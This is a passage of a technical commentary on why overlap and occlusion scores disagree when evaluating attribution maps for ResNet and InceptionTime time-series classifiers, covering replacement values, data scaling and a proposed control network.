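Averaged over networks and methods, the overlap was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the occlusion score was better for class 0 in six. Within the classes, the two scores were only weakly correlated, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.29. Baer and colleagues conclude that the two scores measure different things, and that occlusion does not reliably show whether a map highlights the features that distinguish the classes.

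The averages conceal a large difference between the networks. These are the scores for the two sine-wave datasets, averaged over the three attribution methods and, for occlusion, over both replacements:

| Network, difference between classes | Overlap, class 0 | Overlap, class 1 | Occlusion, class 0 | Occlusion, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, amplitude | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| InceptionTime, amplitude | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
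| ResNet, length | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| InceptionTime, length | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The two scores favour opposite classes for ResNet but the same class for InceptionTime. All four networks classified at least 99.7% of the test series correctly, so the data alone can't explain the disagreement. The occlusion score for InceptionTime favours class 1 on five of the eight datasets.

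### Which disagreements better training could remove

If the classes differ in amplitude, using a perfect attribution map to hide all 60 planted steps removes the evidence in both classes. The output of an ideal network, trained on random gaps that it can recognize, would then fall from about 1 to 0.5 for each class. Lost information therefore does not explain why ResNet responds strongly in class 0 and hardly at all in class 1.

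If the classes differ in length, the ideal network does treat them differently. Hiding a 30-step pattern leaves a gap of 30 steps, which is too short to contain a 60-step pattern. The network remains certain of class 0, and the output doesn't fall at all. Hiding a 60-step pattern leaves a gap that could contain either. The long pattern fits in only one position out of the 91 it could have in the series, while the short one fits in 31 out of 121. The probability of class 1 falls to

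(1/91) / (1/91 + 31/121) = 0.04

A perfect map should therefore get a much better top-first result in class 1. This difference follows from the task, so random-occlusion training can't remove it. But ResNet shows the opposite pattern on the sine waves of different length, which lost information can't explain. A plausible cause is ResNet's response to unfamiliar gaps, and random-occlusion training could help with that.

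The scores also change with the replacement value, which suggests distribution shift. On trends of different amplitude, Integrated Gradients for InceptionTime scores 0.18 in class 0 and 0.33 in class 1 when the hidden steps are filled with noise, but −0.01 and 0.72 when the same steps are filled with zeros, even though the attribution maps are the same. Training on gaps filled with both zeros and noise should bring the two sets of scores closer together, although zeros would remain easier to recognize as gaps.

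Part of the problem may be how Baer and colleagues scaled the data. They standardized the series after adding the patterns, and their description suggests they did this for each series separately. A stronger pattern increases the standard deviation of its series, so dividing by it shrinks the surrounding noise more. For sine waves of different amplitude, the noise outside the wave would have a standard deviation of 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1.

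This has two consequences. First, N(0, 1) noise is then louder than the background, especially in class 1, so occluding with it causes a distribution shift, although training with random occlusion could make the network familiar with it. Second, the background reveals the class. A network could classify more than 90% of the series correctly by measuring only the noise outside the wave, and hiding the wave would not change its output. The occlusion score would then be right and the recorded positions misleading. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such data, warns that networks may exploit systematic differences in signal statistics instead of the planted feature. Scaling all series by the same factor would remove this clue, but random-occlusion training would not.

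ResNet probably did not rely on the background alone, because its Feature Occlusion maps for class 1 overlapped well with the wave (0.68). But the networks could have used both the wave and the background.

Training also won't help when a network uses only part of the pattern. Baer and colleagues suggest that their maps of level shifts mainly highlight the points where the level changes. Suppose a network uses only the first five and last five steps of a 60-step shift, and a map ranks those ten steps highest and the rest at random. The map is perfectly faithful to the network, but its overlap score is about 0.28.

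Training with random occlusion could therefore reduce the disagreements that depend on the replacement value or on how one network reacts to gaps. It can't ensure that the network uses exactly the signal that was planted. Repeating the study with a common scale and networks trained this way would show how much disagreement remains.

A more direct check would use a network whose output cannot depend on part of the signal. We could put two equally informative patterns, A and B, in fixed places and build a first layer that multiplies the time steps containing B by zero. Any relevance a map assigned to B would then be wrong, though we would still not know which steps of A the network uses. Replacing B with any values would leave the output unchanged, so highlighting B would correctly not improve a map's score in an occlusion test.
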